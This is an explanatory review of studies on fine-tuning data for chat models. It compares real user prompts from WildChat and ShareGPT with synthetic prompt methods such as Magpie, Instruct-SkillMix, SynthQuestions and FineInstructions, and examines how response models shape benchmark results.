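| | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 8B trained on its answers | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 8B trained on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold passages | 741 | 808 | 406 | 331 |
| Bulleted lists | 230 | 260 | 116 | 109 |
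| Third-level headings | 135 | 149 | 22 | 32 |
| Paragraphs | 1,217 | 1,237 | 1,222 | 1,210 |

The same pretrained model used more than four times as many third-level headings after training on Qwen's answers as after training on Llama's. Gudibande and colleagues found the same copying of style in 2023, but here two response models answered the same prompts.

One WildChat user asked for a description of a gas giant "with gothic colors", including its chemistry. Llama 3.3 70B wrote several paragraphs of gloomy prose and added short lists of gases and colours. Qwen2.5 72B divided its answer into sections on appearance, chemistry and additional features, with a numbered list of eight substances and a sentence or more about each. Qwen's answer looks more thorough, but it includes the claim that phosphine creates "bioluminescent clouds", which would require living things.

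The two trained Llamas' answers were within about 6% of each other in length, so length can't explain much of the difference in their chat scores. Formatting might, since AlpacaEval 2 does not correct for it. Removing the formatting before judging would test this directly, but Feuer and Hegde don't report doing so.

WildChat-50M also examines the judge's written explanations. The judge used words such as "comprehensive", "complete" and "detailed" more often for the Llama trained on Qwen's answers, and "lacks", "few" and "misleading" more often for the one trained on Llama 3.3 70B's answers. It preferred the Qwen-trained model on 40% of turns and the other on 22.5%, with ties on the rest.

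Llama 3.3 70B itself beat the Qwen-trained Llama on 39% of turns and lost on 16%, so the judge did not reward presentation alone. On five turns, the Qwen-trained Llama lost to the 70B model but beat the small model trained on the 70B model's answers. In four of these, the judge cited factual accuracy as a key reason for that small model's low score. Five turns are very few, but the result fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that imitation passes on style more easily than knowledge.

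This may also explain why two models with nearly equal chat scores can differ so much in how useful their answers are as training data. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B are essentially tied on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, but training on their answers produced scores of 41.0 and 24.9, respectively. Feuer and Hegde suggest that a judge's score reflects several qualities and that the trained model picks up only some of them. If Llama 3.3 70B earned more of its score through accuracy and Qwen through thorough, well-organized answers, Qwen's strengths would be easier to pass on.

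WildChat-50M also tested whether a model learns more from a mixture of styles. A Llama model trained on 500,000 conversations, half answered by Qwen2.5 72B and half by Llama 3.3 70B, scored 39.9 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7 for Qwen's answers alone and 27.4 for Llama's. Mixing answers from two smaller models gave 18.6, slightly below the score for either model's answers alone. On the average of the seven other benchmarks, excluding MT-Bench, neither mixture beat the better model's answers alone.

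A developer therefore has no reason to mix response models for variety. But the first blend lost less than two points even though half its answers came from the weaker source, and training on 250,000 Qwen conversations gave almost as high a score on AlpacaEval 2 as training on 500,000. A model thus seems to learn this style from far less data than the full collection.

### Comparing the effects of prompts and answers

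Feuer and Hegde never changed the prompts, so their experiments show that answers matter but not how much prompts matter by comparison. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, provide part of the missing comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Llama on two sets of 100,000 prompts. One combined prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with others from two older datasets, including synthetic ones. The other came from Magpie, a collection of general synthetic prompts. Six response models answered both sets, with these results on AlpacaEval 2:

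| Response model | Partly real prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Changing the response model moved the score by more than nine points, while changing the prompts moved it by at most 2.4. The partly real set scored 1.3 points higher on average and did better with all six response models on Arena-Hard, another judged chat test. This is modest evidence that real prompts improve chat performance, though the set's advantage could also come from combining several sources. Xu and colleagues were studying response models and didn't make this comparison themselves.

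They also found that a larger response model can be a worse choice than a smaller one from the same family. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model in training, Qwen2.5 7B's answers gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 18.7 and Qwen2.5 32B's gave 16.2. Their explanation is that some good answers are too unlike what the pretrained model would write for it to learn from them easily. They turn this into a score that a developer can calculate before training:

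CAR = r / (1 + βL)

Here r is a reward model's average score for the answers, and L is the pretrained model's average loss on them, which is higher when the model assigns the answers lower probability. The constant β, set to 3, controls how much L affects the combined score. Ranking 19 response models by the combined score gave an average correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by actual results. Ranking them by r alone gave 0.87, so most of the predictive power comes from answer quality.

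Feuer and Hegde found a similar benefit from training a model on answers from its own family. Qwen2 7B scored 27.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers and 15.9 after training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's. Matching families didn't always give the best result, though, because Llama did best when trained on Qwen2.5 72B's answers.

### When mathematics does pass on

Feuer and Hegde conclude that style and completeness pass easily to the trained model even through general chat data, while mathematics and world knowledge are "heritable only when data is curated for that particular purpose". Their comparison of response models supports the claim about style and completeness, but it can't establish the claim about mathematics and world knowledge because none of the six runs included curated mathematics data.

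Both later co-wrote *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which tested such data directly. The project roughly reversed the WildChat-50M experiment by changing the questions and keeping the response model fixed. The team took 31,600 questions from one source at a time, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the results. The best mathematics source gave an average of 58.8 on three mathematics tests and a weak one gave 38.6, so the choice of questions alone changed mathematics scores by 20 points.

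Whether people or models wrote the questions made little difference. A model wrote the questions in the best mathematics source, while people wrote those in the second-best, which scored 58.5. Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern in coding or science either. The human questions mostly came from competitions, forums and textbooks rather than chatbot logs, so these results don't show that real user prompts would work as well. Training on the researchers' final set of 1.2 million examples raised the model's average on 12 tests of mathematics, coding and science from 24.0 to 55.3.

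The choice of response model also affects mathematics skill when the prompts ask for mathematics. Guha and colleagues found that training on answers from QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, gave better results than training on DeepSeek-R1's, although QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the tests. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gave one fixed set of the OpenThoughts prompts to QwQ-32B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Training on answers from the newer R1, the strongest of the three models, gave the best results.

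Training on WildChat may improve mathematics so little partly because the dataset contains little of it. If the 6.1% share that Zhao and colleagues found in their sample holds throughout, about 15,000 of the 250,000 conversations were mathematical. That is still a lot, so the difficulty of the questions or the kind of answer probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long chains of reasoning, while the six models in the WildChat comparison give ordinary chat answers.

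### Re-Wild against the Tülu 3 mix

Feuer and Hegde used their results to build a fine-tuning mix of their own, Re-Wild, from three sources:

| Data | Examples | Intended to improve |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat prompts, answered by Qwen2.5 72B | 246,750 | Chat and instruction following |
| Multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set | 99,800 | World knowledge |
| Persona algebra problems from Tülu 3 | 20,000 | Mathematics |

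Re-Wild is about 40% the size of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. Feuer and Hegde report that Llama 3.1 8B did better on average across their nine benchmarks after training on Re-Wild than on the Tülu 3 mix, especially in chat and instruction following. They chose Re-Wild's three sources by judgment to cover complementary skills and describe no ablation of them, so it is unclear what the algebra problems or multiple-choice questions contributed.

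Much of the win probably comes from using a better response model for chat than GPT-4. When Xu and colleagues trained on GPT-4's answers to their partly real prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 6.6, compared with 19.2 for Qwen2.5 72B's answers. Replacing the GPT-4 answers in the Tülu 3 mix might therefore have closed much of the gap in chat without changing any prompts.

Judged chat scores also strongly influence the nine-benchmark average because they vary most. In the comparison of six response models, using Qwen2.5 72B's answers instead of Llama 3.3 70B's raised this average from 37.5 to 40.5, and AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench accounted for about four-fifths of the rise. A mix that gained 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nothing elsewhere would raise the average by 2.2 points. Re-Wild also did well on some tests without judges, including IFEval, so judged scores are unlikely to explain its whole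 win.

Feuer and Hegde also acknowledge that they did not test coding, which is one of the Tülu 3 mix's main purposes and accounts for about 15% of its prompts. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing It in Post* that training on the Tülu 3 mix raised Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score from 34.8 to 58.5. Re-Wild has no dedicated coding data, only the coding requests WildChat users happened to make. The Tülu 3 mix's many mathematics prompts also had little chance to affect the results, since the only dedicated mathematics test was the MATH version with the faulty scorer.

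Feuer and Hegde's summary for general readers is more cautious than the paper, calling Re-Wild better "by some reasonable measures". Their results are still useful to a developer who wants a good chat model from a small dataset. On those measures, training on real prompts that are free to download, answered again by a well-chosen open model, worked better than training on a much larger and more elaborate mix.

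That advantage may shrink later in post-training. Feuer and Hegde tested only SFT and expect the effect of the response model to differ with other training methods. The 8B Tülu 3 model made most of its chat gains in preference tuning. A model that had already learned Qwen's thorough, well-organized style in SFT might gain much less from that stage.

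## Synthetic prompts written for general chat: Magpie and Instruct-SkillMix

Lambert and colleagues found that chat scores dropped without WildChat and took this as a sign that real user data matters. A few months before Tülu 3 appeared, two other groups had trained 8-billion-parameter models to higher chat scores without user logs. Both used general synthetic prompts, which a model writes to cover a broad range of ordinary chat rather than a single skill. Their results are the best evidence that a model can learn to chat well without real queries, although some of their lead comes from factors other than the prompts.

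### How Magpie gets a chatbot to write the user's message

A chat template uses markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a user's request normally follows this marker, the model continues the text by writing one. It stops when it produces the marker that ends a turn.

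Next, the pipeline puts this request into the full template and has the same model answer it. Together, the two steps produce one training example without seed questions, personas or instructions about what to write. The generated requests include "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?", a puzzle about three unlabelled light switches, and a request for a Python program that adds up a customer's order.

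Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to make the 3 million examples in Magpie-Air, and the 70B version to make the 1 million in Magpie-Pro. Writing the 3 million prompts took about an hour and a half on a server with four GPUs, and answering them took 50 hours.

Magpie uses the same input every time. When Lingo and Chhajer did this to generate exam questions, they got many near-duplicates. The method probably works better for Magpie because an empty user turn could continue in almost any way, while a request for an exam question has only a narrow range of likely continuations. Xu and colleagues also made the word choice more random for part of the data, which made the prompts harder and much more varied but slightly lower in quality.

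The last step is filtering. Llama 3 8B Instruct rates each prompt's difficulty and quality (how clear, specific and coherent it is). A reward model scores the answer, and an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers, finds repeats. For the main Magpie-Pro set, the filter drops repeats, prompts of below-average quality and answers with very low rewards, then keeps the 300,000 remaining examples with the longest answers. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.2% to 29.5%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 21.7% to 25.1%, so about half of the gain seems to come from longer answers.

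### Magpie against ShareGPT, WildChat and UltraChat

Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on each of several datasets. UltraChat and GenQA are earlier synthetic datasets. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user queries. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are controlled for response length and are uncertain by about a point.

| Training data | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
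| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| GenQA | 6,470,000 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 300,000 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Meta's own post-training (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 |

WildChat did better than the two older synthetic datasets, but Magpie beat WildChat by a wide margin with less than half as many conversations. Magpie also matched Meta's own post-training on AlpacaEval 2, though not on Arena-Hard.

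However, the responses came from different models. ChatGPT answered the ShareGPT and UltraChat prompts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered WildChat's, and Llama 3 answered Magpie's. The effect of the response model is large enough to account for much of the gap.

Xu and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2 7B Instruct answer the filtered Magpie-Air prompts. They describe the resulting loss as slight and conclude that Magpie depends little on the response model, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.7 to 15.0, which removed nearly the whole lead over WildChat's 14.6. Their conclusion fits Arena-Hard better, where the score fell only from 14.9 to 13.7 and stayed well above WildChat's 8.7.

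A run with WildChat's prompts answered by Llama 3 8B Instruct is missing. Feuer and Hegde later did something close to this with Llama 3.1 and got 21.1 on AlpacaEval 2, close to Magpie-Air's 22.7. But their judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems to give higher scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 30.8 with that judge, while Lambert and colleagues measured 24.2 for the same model. Allowing for that difference, Magpie's prompts may be several points better than WildChat's.

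In the Magpie group's later comparison, however, the partly real prompts scored an average of 1.3 points higher across six shared response models. Together, these results suggest that real prompts and Magpie prompts differ by a few points at most when the response model is the same, and it isn't clear which is better.

Not all synthetic prompts work this well. Xu and colleagues also used Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate 100,000 examples with the older Self-Instruct method. A model trained on these scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.2 for one trained on the first 100,000 Magpie-Air examples. They found that the Self-Instruct prompts mostly followed the patterns of the seed tasks. Self-Instruct also produces answers differently, so the 13-point gap may not come entirely from the prompts. Still, the gap is much larger than any between real and Magpie prompts.

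### Instruct-SkillMix: a list of skills and a few thousand examples

In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo to list the topics that come up in chatbot conversations, then the skills needed to answer questions on each topic and the types of query a user might send. To make each training example, they picked two skills and a query type at random and asked GPT-4-Turbo for a query that requires both skills, along with a good answer.

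For example, one pair combined critical thinking and communication with literature and language skills. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a message from a high school English teacher who was planning a unit on American literature and wanted activities that go beyond reading the texts. When the second skill was virtual and system design, the message came from an IT manager setting up an online workspace for remote teams. A list of 500 skills allows about 125,000 pairs. Making 4,000 examples cost less than $600.

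After training on these 4,000 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 42.8 on AlpacaEval 2, above the published scores of Claude 3 Opus (40.5) and Llama 3.1 405B (39.3). Mistral 7B scored higher with 1,000 examples (38.3) than with 4,000 (36.7).

These scores are hard to compare with Magpie's because the training was so different. Xu and colleagues trained for two passes over the data, while Kaur and colleagues trained for 15 and saved a copy of the model after each. They kept the copy with the highest win rate on 100 held-out prompts, using the same judge as AlpacaEval 2. In one Mistral run, that copy scored 29.8, while the copy with the lowest error on held-out data, a more conventional choice, scored 16.5. Much of the result therefore depends on long training and on choosing the copy that the judge rates highest.

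Instruct-SkillMix makes a fairer comparison with older datasets. It takes 1,000 prompts from each dataset, has the same model write new answers to all of them, and trains Mistral 7B on each resulting set. It repeats the comparison with a second model writing the answers.

| 1,000 prompts from | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-Turbo answers | MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo answers | AlpacaEval 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers | MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers |
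|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, examples with the longest answers | 19.6 | 6.99 | 19.1 | 7.13 |
| ShareGPT, random sample | 26.0 | 7.19 | 19.8 | 7.06 |
| UltraChat, random sample | 25.6 | 7.39 | – | – |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 38.3 | 7.33 | 25.5 | 6.88 |

When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the training answers, the models trained on real prompts from ShareGPT and synthetic ones from UltraChat scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2, and the Instruct-SkillMix model scored 12 points higher than both. When Claude wrote the answers, the lead over ShareGPT shrank to about six points. On MT-Bench, the Instruct-SkillMix model had no consistent lead, and it scored lowest of the three when Claude wrote the answers.

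Instruct-SkillMix's lead on AlpacaEval 2 may come partly from extra guidance about what a good answer should demonstrate, as well as from better prompts. The generating model writes each query and answer to illustrate particular skills, but it had no such guidance when answering the ShareGPT prompts. Having it answer the Instruct-SkillMix queries again, without the skill names, would separate the two effects.

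### Where the skills come from, and what poor answers do

Kaur and colleagues had first tried extracting the skills from existing data. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the skills in 5,200 examples from Alpaca and 1,000 from UltraChat, then grouped similar skills. The rest of the pipeline was the same.

Skills that GPT-4-Turbo named from scratch usually worked better than the extracted skills. With 4,000 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 42.8 using the named skills and 28.6 using the extracted ones, while Mistral scored 36.7 and 29.8. Gemma 2 9B was an exception at 2,000 examples, scoring 42.1 with the extracted skills and 36.2 with the named ones. Both source datasets are synthetic, so this comparison doesn't show whether skills extracted from real user logs would work better or worse.

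Combining two skills in a prompt mattered much less than having a good list of skills. Mistral scored 38.3 when trained on 1,000 examples built from the named skills, whether each prompt used one skill or two.

Kaur and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the answers in a set of 2,000 examples. In one version, the new answers were limited to a paragraph. In the other, they were long but deliberately sloppy and unhelpful, to imitate crowd workers who don't try. The table gives Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 scores.

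| Answers in the training set | Skills named by GPT-4-Turbo | Skills extracted from datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All good | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| One-fifth limited to a paragraph | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| One-fifth sloppy | 24.6 | 0.8 |

The score of 0.8 should be treated with caution, because the same model fell only from −43.5 to −47.5 on WildBench, where 0 would mean matching GPT-4-Turbo. That is much better than the −80.5 of a Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca, which won 8.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. The paper also gives the same −47.5 for both models trained on sloppy answers, so one of those figures may be a copying error.

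The smaller drops are easier to believe, and Kaur and colleagues suggest that they help explain why crowdsourced training data has been disappointing. This is an argument against careless answers, but it has little relevance to real prompts, since chatbots wrote the answers in WildChat and ShareGPT. Kaur and colleagues don't report a matching test of poor prompts, which would pair vague or badly written requests with good answers.

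### What the chat scores leave out

Neither method improved mathematics much. Llama 3 8B solved 50.0% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and 51.1% after training on 4,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the model trained on the filtered Magpie-Pro set scored 47.9, almost the same as with ShareGPT (48.7) and WildChat (48.8). General chat prompts had about the same effect on mathematics whether people or models wrote them.

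To remedy this, Xu and colleagues added targeted prompts. When a system message describes the model as an assistant for mathematics problems, the user message that the model then writes is usually a mathematics problem. They made 150,000 mathematics, coding and reasoning examples this way, and adding them raised the GSM8K score from 47.9 to 63.1. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which describes the coding model Ling-Coder-Lite, also used Magpie to generate prompts for a range of coding tasks.

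In the table, Lambert and colleagues compare a model they call Magpie 8B with their final Tülu 3 8B and with an 8B model trained on the older Tülu 2 data mix.

| Test | Magpie 8B | Tülu 2 mix, SFT only | Tülu 3 8B, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.0 | 8.9 | 34.5 |
| IFEval | 38.8 | 42.3 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 61.2 | 60.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 14.0 | 43.7 |
| HumanEval | 75.4 | 66.9 | 83.9 |
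| DROP | 49.4 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| Safety | 46.4 | 70.7 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 49.3 | 48.3 | 65.1 |

The Magpie model did very well on chat but scored far below Tülu 3 on almost everything else. Its average was close to that of the model trained on the Tülu 2 mix, even though its chat score was 40 points higher.

Preference tuning probably accounts for about half of that chat score. Xu and colleagues reached 25.1 with SFT alone. They then sampled five answers to each of 100,000 Magpie prompts, had a reward model pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO, which raised the score to 50.1. Lambert and colleagues almost certainly tested a preference-tuned model, since the 49.0 in their table is so close to 50.1. To be fair, that result should be compared with the final Tülu 3 model, which was also preference-tuned, rather than with the SFT version, which scored 12.4.

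Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their table come from models that failed to copy the format of the worked examples in the test prompt or made other repetitive errors. Such errors probably affected Magpie 8B's MATH score of 5.1. Tülu 2 solved about as many GSM8K problems and scored 14.0 on MATH, so Magpie 8B's real ability may be closer to 14.0. That would still be 30 points behind Tülu 3, and the scorer was already lenient, trying three ways of finding the answer.

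The low IFEval score is harder to dismiss, because that test has no worked examples to copy. Magpie 8B's 38.8 is also well below the 53.6 that Tülu 3 scored after SFT without persona data. Few ordinary chat messages demand an exact number of paragraphs, so a model that imitates them will rarely practise following such instructions.

The low safety score may have a similar cause. An automatic classifier flagged less than 1% of the Magpie data as potentially harmful. The data is therefore much cleaner than WildChat, but it gives a model few chances to learn to refuse harmful requests.

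These results support the part of the Tülu 3 claim about skills, since the Magpie model was trained without targeted prompts and did badly on the skills those prompts exercise. They count against the part about general chat needing real queries, at least if AlpacaEval 2 is a good measure of chat.

### Whether the prompts need to be real

When the same model writes the answers, real and synthetic prompts give similar results. ShareGPT tied with UltraChat, and Magpie scored within a few points of real or partly real prompts, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A dataset's breadth plausibly explains how well it works, and the large gap between Magpie and Self-Instruct supports this explanation.

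But breadth can't be the whole explanation either. UltraChat's creators carefully tracked the variety of its topics and wording, and it still did no better than ShareGPT. Using pairs of skills should make Instruct-SkillMix more varied, yet pairing didn't improve results at 1,000 examples. Kaur and colleagues credit the detailed situations in their queries, which give an answer many parts to address. If they are right, a good chat prompt gets a strong model to write a long, well-organized answer. This would fit Feuer and Hegde's finding that the trained model easily picks up thoroughness and organization.

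Magpie may also depend indirectly on real queries. Meta post-trained Llama 3 on more than 10 million examples that it has not released. If people wrote many of those prompts, Magpie may be recovering an approximation of them. It is unclear how this would work, because a model trained only on the assistant's side of conversations is not trained to predict the user's words. Xu and colleagues report that the method works even on such models and suggest that they still memorize something about the distribution of prompts, but leave this for later research.

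Some of the prompts may come more from pretraining. One reads like a forum post, describing two colours in a cup of coffee and asking whether the reader has ever seen this. Another reads like a textbook exercise, giving the mean and standard deviation of a salary survey, but ends without asking a question. Magpie prompts are probably a mix of user requests and other text from the web, and nobody outside Meta can check the proportions.

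Kaur and colleagues similarly say that their skill names draw on what GPT-4-Turbo learned about people's needs during training. Both experiments therefore show that a developer can get high chat scores without collecting user logs if someone else has already trained a good chat model. They don't show that such a model could exist if nobody had ever collected real requests. A generator can also draw only on its training data for what users want, so its prompts may miss new kinds of request. Later methods address this by generating prompts from real queries.

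The benchmarks may also fail to measure what real prompts add. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that synthetic data can lack depth and authenticity, and points to the ambiguous requests and mid-conversation changes of language in WildChat. Magpie's quality filter rates prompts on clarity and specificity, so it removes many of the vague messages typical of real users. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that both the chat benchmarks and their own data contain too few vague or ambiguous queries. A model could do well on all of these benchmarks without having to interpret a request like "make a ceer model paragraph".

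They also write that their results "look stronger on paper than they actually are", because a model that wins half its comparisons with a leading model may still give unsuitable answers too often for real use. On WildBench, which penalizes bad answers more heavily, the Llama model that had beaten Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval 2 scored −36.9, well below Claude's −21.2. A better test of real prompts would be to train one model on WildChat prompts and another on Magpie prompts, with all answers from the same response model, and compare the two on a random sample of new user messages, including the vague ones.

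## Generating new prompts from real ones: SynthQuestions and FineInstructions

Magpie and Instruct-SkillMix depend on what a model has already learned about people's requests. Two later projects, SynthQuestions and FineInstructions, start from recorded queries and use a model to produce many more like them. SynthQuestions imitates the kinds of situations that lead people to ask something and creates new wording, while FineInstructions keeps much of the user's wording and changes the subject. Both take their new subjects from web documents, which are far more plentiful than chatbot logs.

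### From a query to its situation, and back again

In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) began with 1.92 million conversations from seven collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. They kept the user's first message from each conversation and removed non-English messages and near-duplicates, which left 690,000 messages. Llama 3 70B Instruct then scored each message on seven qualities, such as being specific, being complex and requiring technical accuracy, with one point for each. About 29,000 messages, or 4%, earned all seven points and became the seed set, RealQuestions. Not every seed is real, because one of the seven collections, UltraChat, is synthetic.

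The pipeline next works backwards from each seed query to a plausible origin. It picks out the query's key concepts, searches Google for them and takes the top result as the source document. Llama then reads the query and the document and describes who might have asked, and why. In one of the examples given to Llama as a guide, a user asks how to make more money from data on the best-selling products in an Etsy shop. The document is a guide to selling on Etsy, and the imagined user is a vendor who wants to advertise but doesn't know where, and who has no use for general advice. Nobody knows whether this guess is right, but it only has to show how a document could lead someone to a question.

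A model then receives a new web document and some of these reconstructed cases, makes up a user with a motive, and writes that user's request. Given a paper on testing thyroid samples, for example, it made up a medical researcher who was developing a diagnostic tool. In the resulting prompt, the researcher asks how to design a tool that detects several mutations at once and avoids the false negatives of current tests.

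Most of the documents come from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Zhu and colleagues added mathematical and coding documents to strengthen reasoning. They scored the new prompts on the same seven qualities, discarded those with fewer than three points, and kept the highest-scoring ones on each topic. The final dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million prompts.

### SynthQuestions against real and synthetic sets

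The table shows how Llama 3 8B scored after fine-tuning on different datasets. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and ARC-C consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MMLU | ARC-C | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (real) | 9.1 | 4.8 | 66.0 | 58.5 | 48.7 |
| WildChat (real) | 14.6 | 8.7 | 66.0 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Evol-Instruct (synthetic) | 8.5 | 5.1 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
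| GenQA (synthetic) | 9.1 | 3.0 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 43.1 |
| OpenHermes (synthetic) | 9.9 | 4.4 | 65.7 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| MAmmoTH2 (questions and answers from web pages) | 18.5 | 16.6 | 64.2 | 82.2 | 70.4 |
| SynthQuestions | 18.9 | 15.4 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 70.5 |

SynthQuestions beat both real datasets on chat and on GSM8K, where it led by more than 20 points, but it made no difference on MMLU. MAmmoTH2 was about as good as SynthQuestions on chat and better on ARC-C and MATH (35.8 against 22.7 on MATH), though its model was also trained on extra mathematics and coding data. SynthQuestions did better on IFEval (57.1 against 43.9).

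The lead over WildChat is hard to attribute to the prompts. The SynthQuestions responses appear to come from Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Zhu and colleagues call the data generator, while the WildChat responses come from older OpenAI models. SynthQuestions also adapted its seven qualities from those used to choose Arena-Hard's questions, so its prompts probably resemble that test more than ordinary users' messages do. The comparison leaves out Magpie, whose filtered set had already produced higher scores on both chat tests with the same base model.

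RealQuestions makes a fairer comparison, because Zhu and colleagues discarded the old responses to its prompts. Training on the 29,000 real prompts gave 16.8 on AlpacaEval 2. A random 100,000 prompts from SynthQuestions gave 15.6, and the full million gave 18.9. If the same model answered both sets, the highly selective set of real prompts did about as well as a synthetic set more than three times its size, and the full synthetic set scored only about two points higher. The generator's advantage is supply, since only 4% of the real messages met the standard and these logs can't provide a million prompts of this kind.

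The large gain on GSM8K came from the mathematical and coding documents chosen for reasoning, much as targeted data improved mathematics in Tülu 3. With 100,000 examples, the model scored 58.3, but only 50.3 when all the documents came from FineWeb, which is about what Llama 3 8B scored before any fine-tuning in Kaur and colleagues' tests. The AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed without the mathematical and coding documents, so the improvement in chat came from the general prompts.

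Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the imagined situations matter. They showed Llama some RealQuestions prompts and asked for more, with no document, user or motive. Training on 100,000 of the resulting prompts gave a score of about 10.7 on AlpacaEval 2, five points below the full method, so real examples alone were evidently not enough to get good new prompts. But the experiment removed the document and the situation together, so it's unclear which helped.

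A smaller experiment suggests that the situation itself has some value. *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (2024) used a Llama model to sort Magpie prompts by whether they could arise from a practical, everyday situation. Training on 10,000 prompts that fit such a situation gave consistently better results than training on 10,000 that didn't.

The best-controlled result for SynthQuestions comes from preference tuning. Zhu and colleagues ran DPO on the same fine-tuned model with 100,000 prompts from each of four synthetic datasets. Llama 3 70B wrote five responses to every prompt and the same reward model ranked them, so only the prompts differed. The model trained on SynthQuestions scored 24.8 on Arena-Hard, while the other three scored between 15.6 and 19.6. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was also about five points higher. The choice of prompts clearly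 mattered, but the comparison didn't include a dataset of real prompts.

### FineInstructions: real wording with new subjects

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected about 21.5 million queries and turned roughly 18 million of them into templates. Most came from the forums Stack Exchange and Reddit or from GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions. About 6% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

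Suppose a user typed "what effects does insomnia have?" A small model trained for this step replaces "insomnia" with a slot, giving "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" It also describes the kind of document that could fill the slot and answer the question. An embedding model then finds web documents that fit the description. One match is a mailing-list message in which people with diabetes argue about how often to floss.

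Another small model fills the slot, producing "what effects does diabetes have?", and assembles an answer from the message. The answer is that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease and a dry mouth, which lead to more cavities and lost teeth. (The insomnia query is invented, but the template, the message and the answer are among the paper's examples.)

At least 80% of each answer must be text from the document. To save computing time, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a program copies in the rest. A judge model then scores each question and answer from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those rated 4 or 5.

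The diabetes example also shows a weakness of the method. The answer is reasonable, but it mentions only teeth because that was the subject of the message. It even copies the message's misspelling "xerosomia" and the correction that follows it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that complex templates are hard to match and fill. One long template, which seems to come from a request for help with a technical report, became a request about a medical note, with the odd remark that the note "is healthcare-related".

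This difficulty changes the mix of sources in the data. Stack Exchange supplied about half of the original queries but at most 1% of the finished instructions, probably because few web pages fit such specific questions. GooAQ supplied about a seventh of the queries but half of the instructions. About 15% of the instructions came from WildChat and LMSYS templates.

Patel and colleagues use this data in place of ordinary pretraining. From one 300-billion-token collection of documents, they made more than a billion instructions, about a thousand times as many as in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same number of tokens in each form, then tested them without further training. MT-Bench-101 is a judged chat test, scored out of 10.

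| What the model trained on | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | How often the FineInstructions model beat it on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Documents that a model had rephrased | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Questions and answers that a model wrote from documents | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

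This is only indirect evidence about post-training. The model trained on plain documents had never practised answering requests, and a developer would normally post-train it before use. Nobody has tested whether the advantage would survive that step. Some of it looks like practice at answering. On MixEval's questions from DROP, which supply a passage, FineInstructions raised the score from 13.6 to 38.0. On those from TriviaQA, which require the model to recall a fact, it scored 20.9 compared with 20.4. (In a smaller run with 23 billion tokens, TriviaQA did improve, from 3.2 to 13.2.)

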